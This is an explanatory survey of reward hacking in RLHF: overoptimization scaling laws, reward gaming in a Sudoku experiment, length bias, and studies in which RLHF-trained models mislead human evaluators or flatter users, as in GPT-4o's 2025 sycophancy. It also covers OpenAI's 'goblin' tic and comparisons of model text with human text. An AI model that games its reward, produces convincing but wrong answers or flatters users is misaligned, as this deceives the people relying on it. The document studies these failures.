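Most requests to a chat assistant, such as drafting a letter, have no single correct answer. Developers therefore record which of several answers people prefer and train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. They then train the assistant to write answers that get high scores from the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its proxy loss is the negative of the reward model's score.

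### From comparisons to a reward

The training data for a reward model usually consist of pairs of answers to the same request, with a label for the one the rater preferred. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, use the standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

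1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

Equal scores give each output a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Training minimises the log-loss of these predictions on the recorded choices. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change them.

Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the language model unchanged, draws *n* answers to each request and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so training maximises

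average reward − *λ* × KL divergence from the starting model,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(*r*/*λ*). Small differences in reward can therefore have large effects when *λ* is small.

Suppose a reward model scores answers containing a certain word 0.1 points higher than equally good answers without it, although people are indifferent to the word. For a pair that differs only in this way, the model predicts a preference of 52.5% instead of 50%, which raises the log-loss by about 0.001 nats. If 1% of answers contain the word, about one pair in 50 has it in just one answer, so the average loss rises by about 0.000025 nats, too little for anyone to notice. But with a penalty coefficient of *λ* = 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the bonus multiplies the odds of the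 word by exp(0.1/0.04), or about 12, and the share of answers containing it rises from 1% to 11%. Even with a penalty three times as strong, the share would rise to 2.3%.

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, deliberately produced a more extreme case. They trained a small model to complete Sudoku grids. The reward was a classifier's estimate of whether the grid was valid. The classifier had been trained on a million labelled grids, including 500 invalid ones mislabelled as valid. All 500 ended in the digit 7, and no other grid in the training set did. On held-out grids the classifier was right 99.3% of the time. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the reference solutions. Fewer than 15% were valid, although the average reward implied that more than 80% were. A model trained with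 log-loss on the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right.

Counting the final digits exposes this failure, and Pang and colleagues could have done the same count before training, because every grid ending in 7 in the classifier's data had the wrong label. In practice, a developer would have to think of checking the last digit. Pang and colleagues found a similar effect in a translation experiment with real expert annotations. The learned reward for an ellipsis was always close to 1, and the share of translations containing one rose to more than three quarters during training.

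### When further optimisation makes answers worse

Because collecting human judgements at every stage of training is expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

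For best-of-*n* sampling, the gain in gold score followed the formula

gain = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted for each proxy. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and beyond twice that distance the answers are worse than the starting model's. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with *n* up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula with *β* ln *d* in place of *βd* fitted best. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although this may depend on the settings.

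Simple random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores would partly select for noise. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. The proxies must therefore have made errors of another kind, such as larger errors on answers unlike those they were trained on.

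Gao and colleagues could check the gold score throughout this experiment because they had built it in. In practice, developers need fresh human judgements instead, which they can collect for only a sample of outputs. The gold model is also an imperfect judge of quality, so the experiment measures how far one network diverges from another.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the gold scores of possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K* nats, the average gain can't exceed

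*σ* √(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*)),

where *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. The logarithm appears because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If every answer were relevant (*p* = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise this ceiling by only 37%. The formula also implies that developers should let *K* grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

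Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of *M*. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fit about as well as its square root, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The gold scores came from a model, and the researchers have not yet tested the rule with human preferences.

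An imperfect proxy does not always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. Such a proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-*n* sampling does no harm. The paper also describes an experiment by Wahi in which a changed prompt raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had begun to mimic the wording that the score rewarded, and it identified defects no more precisely than before.

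Newer training methods show the same pattern as Gao's reward models. In rubric-based training, a language model judges each answer against a list of criteria, such as "well-organized", and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weaker judge and also graded its answers to separate test questions with a stronger judge from another company. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

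A judge that was too strict or too lenient by the same amount throughout would shift a whole curve up or down, but could not make one curve fall while the other rose. The stronger judge might still have become less accurate as the answers changed, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers, which had become less varied and more like templates. Opening every answer with a bulleted summary, for example, can satisfy the criterion "well-organized" whatever the content. Leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step reduced the fall on science questions to 16 to 18 points. The stronger judge was available before training, but it cost 20 times as much per word, which is why developers tend to train on the cheaper one.

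### Longer answers

RLHF tends to make answers longer, and Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the improvement in reward comes from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and automatically generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). They then grouped the answers by length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. In the standard WebGPT run, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, but few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. A second run with a stronger KL penalty gives a fairer estimate, 15%. For RLCD, 27% remained in the standard run and 19% with the stronger penalty. For Stack, more than half of the gain remained, perhaps because the starting model's answers were already close to the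 length limit.

They also dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a chosen length. AI judges, prompted to imitate human raters, compared each version with the starting model. In the table, 50% means the judges had no overall preference, and lengths are in tokens.

| Preferences | Starting length | Learned reward: length, win rate | Length-only reward: length, win rate | Longest of 8 samples: length, win rate |
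|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230, 58% | 118, 56% | 141, 48% |
| Stack | 203 | 257, 58% | 252, 59% | 249, 57% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94, 63% | 98, 64% | 117, 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. But length cannot be the full explanation, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than length-only training did, yet a lower win rate. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, and so pushed it towards more descriptive ones. The AI judges may also favour long answers.

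Length is easy to measure, and developers can check whether raters favor it before training by counting how often they chose the longer answer. In all three datasets, they did so slightly more than half the time. That small imbalance gave little indication of how heavily a reward model would rely on length. The WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that length no longer predicted the preferred answer, the model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Some of the preference for length may be legitimate, since a longer answer can contain more information, but a reward model that relies on length this heavily can't distinguish useful detail from padding.

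### Answers that people wrongly approve

Human judges can make the same mistakes as the reward models that learn from them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could make answers more convincing without making them more correct. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from either a general reward model, based on preferences from a public chatbot comparison site, or a task-specific one, based on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the other, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks people tended to run. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

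| Task and reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Share of wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward model. Counting correct answers revealed the gap, and the answer key and the full set of program tests both existed before training. When Wen and colleagues used correctness itself as the reward, correctness improved, and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

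A later re-examination weakens this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that neither reward model for the questions received the passage, so the reward models could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. The language model received only the start of the passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

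They then gave both models the full passage and used a newer language model that could process it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for much of the difference. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design because human evaluators often lack information too, but they do not mention the shortened passages in their paper.

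Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluations. The original evaluations still show that people approved more wrong answers after training on a reward that could not reflect whether an answer was correct, but they are weak evidence about RLHF with a reward model that has the information it needs. The programming results have the same problem to a lesser degree, because about a third of the task descriptions were cut short.

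Other work is consistent with Wen's original conclusion. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes how a deployed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, flattered users to an extreme degree after an update in April 2025, and praised one who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet.

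### Style copied without the facts

People's approval can also mislead developers when training involves no reward model. In 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers with ordinary log-loss and claimed to have nearly matched ChatGPT. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained such models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better.

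Scores on a test of factual knowledge, however, fell. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with short factual answers, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 17 before the imitation training and 10 after it. The 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The same training made the style of the answers more like ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the model without imitation training also used a list 13% of the time, and the imitation model did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

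The factual test, the starting model's score on it, and the style measures were all available before training, but the style measures alone would have suggested success. One likely reason the style and factual results differed is that every training example shows ChatGPT's style, while any particular fact appears rarely if at all. Imitation did improve factual answers when the training data concentrated on them. After training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had generated to resemble Natural Questions, the two models scored 22 and 27. These results come from small models from 2023. The finding about ratings is the most likely to carry over, because raters without specialist knowledge or time to check facts still have little to judge except style.

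### Goblins in ChatGPT

The researchers in these experiments knew what to measure, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a case in which the developers learned this only after release. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not seem alarming at the time.

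The creatures appeared even more often with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so an average Nerdy response had nearly 80 times as many mentions as an average response without that setting. The personality's instructions, which called for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness, partly explained the difference.

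OpenAI suspected that training had amplified the habit. Staff used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with or without them. A network uses the same parameters whatever its instructions, so a change learned under one set can carry over to others. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which it reused some of the model's outputs for later fine-tuning. Some of these outputs contained the creature words, so the fine-tuning made the words still more likely. The fine-tuning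 data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered training examples containing the words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after that personality was removed. For Codex, OpenAI added a stopgap instruction to the model's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids the model to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant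 to the user's request.

### How far OpenAI's account can be trusted

OpenAI could examine rewards, training data and real conversations that no outsider can see, so its account is good evidence that the words became more common in a widely used product and that one of OpenAI's rewards tended to favour them. The evidence that the reward caused the increase is weaker. OpenAI does not report training a second model without that reward, the kind of comparison that Singhal and colleagues could make with small models. The drop in March shows that many mentions came from users of the Nerdy personality, but retiring it removed both the playful instructions and everything the model had learned to do under them, so the drop cannot separate their effects. Mentions rose in parallel with and without those instructions, which fits OpenAI's explanation but would also fit any other cause that acted on both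 conditions.

OpenAI's published figures also omit the absolute rate of "goblin", the number of datasets and the average difference in reward, which readers would need to judge the size of the effect. The 76.2% is the share of datasets, not of individual comparisons, in which the reward favoured the creature word. A reward unaffected by the words would still favour them in about half of the datasets by chance. If the tendency appeared in 16 of 21 datasets, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about once in 75 audits. If it appeared in 160 of 210, chance would be practically ruled out.

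A company also chooses which of its mistakes to publish. This one was harmless and funny, and less amusing habits may not get the same attention.

### Why no evaluation raised the alarm

OpenAI contrasts the goblins with ordinary bugs, which show up as a falling evaluation score or a sudden jump in a training metric. Most evaluations grade answers one at a time for correctness or helpfulness, and a goblin in a metaphor seldom makes an answer wrong. The training reward could not reveal the problem either, because it tended to be higher when the creatures appeared. A harmless word was occurring too often across many conversations, and users and employees noticed only because they read so many of them.

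OpenAI could have run its audit before using the reward. The audit would have required only outputs from the starting model, the reward's scores for them, and a comparison of the average scores of outputs with and without each word. Counting words in the outputs of successive model versions would also have revealed the increase before release. Neither check requires suspecting goblins in advance. However, among tens of thousands of words, some will differ by chance, and measuring a rare word takes many outputs.

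## Comparisons of model text with human text

Linguists can look for habits like ChatGPT's goblins before users complain about them. They collect human texts, have a model write texts of the same kind, and count the same features in both, such as words, grammatical constructions, sentence lengths or repeated sequences. With thousands of texts in each set, chance accounts for very little of any difference.

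The result depends on how well the model texts match the human texts. News reports and recipes differ in grammar whoever writes them, so a mismatch in genre could look like a difference between people and models. Researchers therefore give the model either the opening of a human text, its headline, or a description of the situation, and compare the output with what a person wrote in the same circumstances. One person's writing also varies from page to page. To account for this, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scales the gap between model and human text by the usual variation between two consecutive passages of human text.

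Comparing model text with matched human text seldom reveals the cause of a difference. Comparing pairs of models that differ only in their later training comes closest to an experiment.

### Grammar and vocabulary in matched continuations

For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts. The texts were academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. The researchers had six models continue the first passage for another 500 words in the same style, tone and diction, then compared the results with the human second passage. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, each with and without instruction tuning. After the researchers removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts had a continuation from every model.

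Software then counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. One is the present participial clause, as in "Leaning on the rail, she watched the boats". The instruction-tuned models used such clauses at two to five times the human rate, with GPT-4o highest at 5.3 times. GPT-4o also used 2.1 times as many nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") as humans did, but about half as many passives that leave out who acted. The base Llama models were much closer to human rates. Larger models showed mostly the same patterns as smaller ones.

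The vocabulary differed even more. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its continuations, although most of the originals were in genres where the word is rare.

A classifier using only the 66 counts correctly identified which of seven sources a text came from 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its errors confused two versions of the same model. It mistook only 4.2% of model texts for human ones and 9.8% of human texts for model ones.

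Part of the difference may come from the task. A human passage from the middle of a novel does not need a conclusion, while a model asked for 500 words may round off its text. Reinhart and colleagues suspect that the GPT-4o models tend to write grand summarising sentences. The classifiers also transferred poorly to scientific abstracts written by an older model, so the exact pattern depends on the model and the genre.

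### Five kinds of writing

Giving a model 500 words to continue also gives it the style to copy. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, instead described each situation to the model, such as the topic of a conversation or the summary of a news story. They tested seven instruction-tuned open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families on conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news. All the human texts predate ChatGPT.

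Researchers turned each text into 67 feature counts and measured the distance between 600 human and 600 model texts using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. Two samples of human text also differ a little by chance, but in repeated draws their squared distance rarely exceeded about 0.0025. The squared distance between model and human text was above that limit for every model and every kind of writing. Showing the models up to three human examples usually reduced the distance a little, but never brought it within the limit.

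No model was the most human-like in every genre. Qwen models came closest in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B in academic writing and how-to articles. All the models used more participial clauses and nominalisations than people did, except for the Qwen models in stories. In conversation, the models wrote too formally, with less of the personal involvement typical of speech. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that ChatGPT varies its style between genres less than people do, and that it tends to use nouns rather than verbs.

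The models' texts also varied less than the human texts in four of the five kinds of writing, but more in conversation, so the direction of this error depends on what the model is writing.

### Two generations of models writing news

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines and first three words. The older models were base versions of LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral from 2023. The newer models, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, a later Mistral and GPT-4o, were instruction-tuned.

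They parsed every sentence with a detailed computer grammar of English and measured the variety of constructions with the Shannon index, which is the entropy of their frequencies. Four equally common constructions have an index of 1.39. If one makes up 85% of cases and the others 5% each, the index falls to 0.59. Human text had the most varied sentence structure in both years, and the newer models' text had the least. For lexical types, which classify words by how they behave in a sentence, the 2023 models' text was more varied than the journalists', and the newer models' text was less varied.

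The journalists' writing hardly changed between the two periods, but the models' sentence lengths changed a great deal:

| Texts | Average sentence length (tokens) | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% | 13% |
| Base models, 2023 | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| *New York Times*, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 12% |
| Instruction-tuned models, 2025 | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 2% |

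The newer models' average sentence is 15% to 35% longer than the journalists', which a reader might not notice. The difference is much clearer in the share of short sentences, which falls from about a third in the journalists' text to almost zero in the models'. The models' long sentences are also simpler. The grammar software took an average of 30 seconds to process a sentence of 36 to 40 tokens written by a journalist in 2025, and 17 seconds for one by GPT-4o.

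This comparison can't show that instruction tuning caused the change. The newer models also differ in size, training data and design, and they received a different prompt, which told them to write as a professional journalist and suggested a length of two or three sentences.

### Diversity measures and sampling settings

Studies of vocabulary disagree about whether models use more or fewer different words than people. The simplest measure is the type–token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), human reviews of scientific papers had a ratio of 0.73, and reviews by twelve models had ratios from 0.57 to 0.70. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, and the models' reviews averaged 194 to 516 words against 155 for people. But length can't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.3 70B had the shortest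 reviews of the twelve models and also the lowest ratio.

A measure called MTLD is less affected by text length. It is the average number of words a text runs before its type–token ratio drops below a fixed threshold, usually 0.72, so a higher value means a more varied vocabulary. In the largest group in *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, texts of middling originality, model texts averaged 191 and human texts 97. This is the opposite of the result for reviews.

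The sampling settings alone can produce either result. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) used one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to generate counterparts to 2,000 human texts under 37 settings. A temperature of 1 uses the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures favour probable tokens more strongly. Top-*p* sampling at 0.95 keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely.

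| Text | MTLD |
|---|---|
| Human | 95 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 28 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 39 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 70 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 121 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 685 |
| Top-*p* 0.95 | 84 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 428 |

The output became nonsense at temperatures above 1, so a high score does not show that the writing is good. A setting that removes only extremely improbable tokens scored 93, almost the human value, but its vocabulary still grew faster with text length than in human writing (an exponent of 0.64 versus 0.59). Text generated with a setting chosen to match human writing on one statistic can therefore still differ from it on another.

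A model's reported diversity is hard to interpret without its sampling settings. Gude and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a repetition penalty of 1.05. These settings may account for part of the gap between their models and the journalists. Nieth and colleagues sampled from the models' unmodified probabilities and still found large grammatical differences, so those differences do not come from the sampling settings.

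### Repeated sequences in long stories

Most of these comparisons use passages of a few hundred words. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) studies stories up to the length of a novel, including some by GPT-5, using a statistic that measures how much a text reuses its own earlier wording.

The calculation starts by counting repeated blocks of characters. The word "banana" contains five overlapping blocks of two letters: ba, an, na, an, na. Three are distinct, so two are repeats. In general, a text of *n* characters has *T* = *n* − *m* + 1 blocks of length *m*, and if *K* are distinct, *T* − *K* are repeats. Tanaka-Ishii counts these for every block length. In one English novel of almost 600,000 characters, blocks of up to about 60 characters recurred. When its characters were shuffled at random, repeats disappeared at much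 shorter lengths.

The number of repeats depends heavily on the length of the text, so the next step converts block frequencies into an entropy:

*H*₂(*m*) = −log₂ (sum of *p*² over all blocks of length *m*),

where *p* is the frequency of each block. The sum is the probability that two blocks picked at random are identical. If they match once in 1,024 times, the entropy is 10 bits, as if the text were choosing among 1,024 equally likely blocks.

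A finite text shows only some of the blocks its author could have written, so the entropy measured from it is too low. Tanaka-Ishii estimates the effective number of possible blocks, *S*, from the share of repeats, and corrects the entropy by adding log₂(1 + *S*/*T*), where *T* is the number of blocks in the text. The correction is small when *T* is much larger than *S*.

The last step is to fit a curve to how the corrected entropy grows with block length *m*. One candidate is proportional to *m* to the power *β*. For a series of coin tosses, *β* is 1 because every extra toss adds the same amount of entropy. A lower *β* means that entropy grows more slowly, which Tanaka-Ishii interprets as stronger reuse of earlier wording. The other candidate is proportional to (log₂ *m*) to the power *γ*, and a lower *γ* also means slower growth. Both curves fit the texts fairly well.

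Each model wrote 100 stories in 20 parts. For each model, the human texts were 100 books or excerpts of similar length from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books.

| Model | Average length (characters) | *β*, model | *β*, human | *γ*, model | *γ*, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35,000 | 0.347 | 0.414 | 0.773 | 0.804 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 111,000 | 0.424 | 0.406 | 0.894 | 0.848 |
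| GPT-5 Mini | 347,000 | 0.505 | 0.396 | 1.031 | 0.892 |
| GPT-5 | 601,000 | 0.485 | 0.371 | 1.043 | 0.882 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's entropy grew more slowly than that of human stories, and GPT-5's grew faster. Doubling the block length multiplies the fitted entropy by about 1.40 for GPT-5 and 1.29 for the human texts. Later models have therefore gone past the human value. Tanaka-Ishii describes a steady rise with model size. This holds for *γ*, but GPT-5's *β* is slightly below GPT-5 Mini's. The longer stories do not explain the rise, because the human values changed much less over the same range of lengths.

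GPT-5's stories were also more alike, with a standard deviation in *β* of 0.05, compared with 0.11 for the human texts. GPT-5 and human writing differed little on an older statistic, based only on the longest repeated sequence in a text, except that GPT-5's values again varied less.

The human sample is a weak point. Old books differ from modern fiction in more than authorship, and the selection included any language with an alphabet, which may explain some of the sample's wide spread. Writing in 20 parts may also affect how a model reuses its wording. Tanaka-Ishii suggests the limits of next-token training as a possible cause, but the study did not test any cause.

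### Two opposite results on compressibility

Compression software such as gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies and giving frequent symbols shorter codes. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so repetitive text has a low ratio.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, found that model text compresses more than human text. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, found that it compresses less, with average compression ratios of 0.587 for model text and 0.541 for human text. Both papers used gzip and the same ratio, so the way they measured compression can't explain the conflict.

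Length may explain part of the difference. A short text has few earlier strings to refer back to, so its ratio is higher regardless of who wrote it. Hadad and colleagues limited their main comparison to texts of 466 to 489 words, while Creanga and Dinu do not report matching their texts by length. If their model texts were shorter, that alone would raise the ratio.

Hadad and colleagues also found that the difference depends on length. They measured the ratio in Reinhart's continuations again after each additional sentence. The ratio levelled off for human text, while model text kept becoming more compressible after about 20 sentences. Articles in Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia in which a model rewrites Wikipedia pages, were also more compressible than the originals once they were long enough. Among short posts, those from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, compressed slightly less than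 human posts on Reddit.

The studies also used different models. Hadad and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3, while Creanga and Dinu had only 200 samples from a collection whose machine text comes mostly from Bloomz, an older model. The GPT-4o texts had a fairly varied vocabulary but were highly compressible, which suggests that they repeat patterns longer than single words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) similarly found that people vary their phrases much more than models do.

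The evidence that 500-word passages by GPT-4o and Llama 3 are more compressible than human text is fairly good, because the human and model passages were matched in length and continued the same openings. Neither study supports a general rule about model text. Running both sets of models on the same prompts at several fixed lengths would show how much of the conflict between the studies comes from the models and how much from length.

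A text can be hard to compress and still be predictable. In Creanga and Dinu's sample, the model text was harder to compress than the human text but easier for GPT-2 to predict, with a perplexity of 30 against 40. Gzip uses only the text it is compressing, while GPT-2 has learned which words usually follow each other in English, so it can predict common wording even in a text that rarely repeats itself.

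### What changes after pre-training

Llama 3 comes in base and instruction-tuned versions that share the same initial training, so differences between them must come from the later training or from the way each version responds to a prompt. The comparisons by Reinhart and Hadad use the same continuations and give different answers about which version is closer to human text:

| Measure | Base Llama 3 | Instruction-tuned Llama 3 |
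|---|---|---|
| Grammatical features | Close to human rates | Far from human rates on many features |
| Most overused words | Mainly names and rare words, up to 52 times the human rate | "Unease", "palpable" and similar words, up to 101 times |
| Accuracy of a simple classifier against human text | About 75% | Typically 93–98% |
| Compression and repetition | Further from human text | Closer to human text |

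Base models sometimes repeat themselves excessively. The word "Deborah" was 52 times too common, largely because one text by the smaller base model repeated it 308 times. The later training appears to reduce such repetition but add a dense, noun-heavy style that overuses certain words. This is consistent with the results on entropy drift, where instruction tuning corrected one error in generated text and introduced another.

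Base models use individual features at roughly the same rates as people (the marginal distributions), but in combinations that people seldom use (the joint distribution). The simple classifier adds up the evidence from each feature separately, but a more flexible one that can use combinations usually reached 93% to 98% accuracy for base models too.

The later training usually combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Reinhart and colleagues could not tell which stage produced the style, because the companies do not publish the details. Gude and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Kirk and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made outputs much less diverse than fine-tuning alone. This is evidence that the reward causes some of the loss of variety, but it does not show where the participial clauses come from.

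Nieth and colleagues suggest that the amount of tuning may affect how closely a model's text resembles human text. Apertus 70B, tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to human text than Llama 3.3 70B, tuned on more than 10 million, in everything except conversation. This is weak evidence because the two models differ in many other ways. A direct test would be to train copies of one base model, stop each after a different stage, and count the same features in the text they produce.

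### Excess words in published writing

Researchers can also look for patterns typical of model text in writing that people publish. The excess-vocabulary method estimates how often each word would have appeared if pre-ChatGPT trends had continued, then compares the estimate with the word's actual frequency. *Who Accommodates Whom?* cites earlier research in which characteristic words such as "delves" appeared in biomedical abstracts up to 28 times as often as expected. Another study found signs of model use in up to 17.5% of computer science abstracts by early 2024. Both figures are more than two years old.

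A large excess in a word's frequency shows that writing has changed, but it does not measure how many texts involved a model. Suppose 0.1% of abstracts would normally contain a word and 2.8% now do. If people's own habits have stayed the same, models had a part in at least the extra 2.7%. The share could be much larger, because most texts written with a model will not contain that word. It would be about 27% if the word appears in 10% of texts written with a model, but only about 5% if it appears in half of them. How often the word appears in these texts depends on the model, the prompt and how much the author edits afterwards.

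The assumption about people's habits is doubtful too. *Who Accommodates Whom?* also cites evidence that interacting with language models changes how people speak, so writers may pick up a model's words without using it to write. Others may use a model and then delete words known as signs of AI, which would hide its involvement.

Grammar distinguishes model text from human text less clearly in scientific writing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that language models use more negations and adverbial clauses than human authors and mention fewer dates. A statistical model based on linguistic features separated the two kinds of text only moderately well, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

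### When a difference from human prose is a fault

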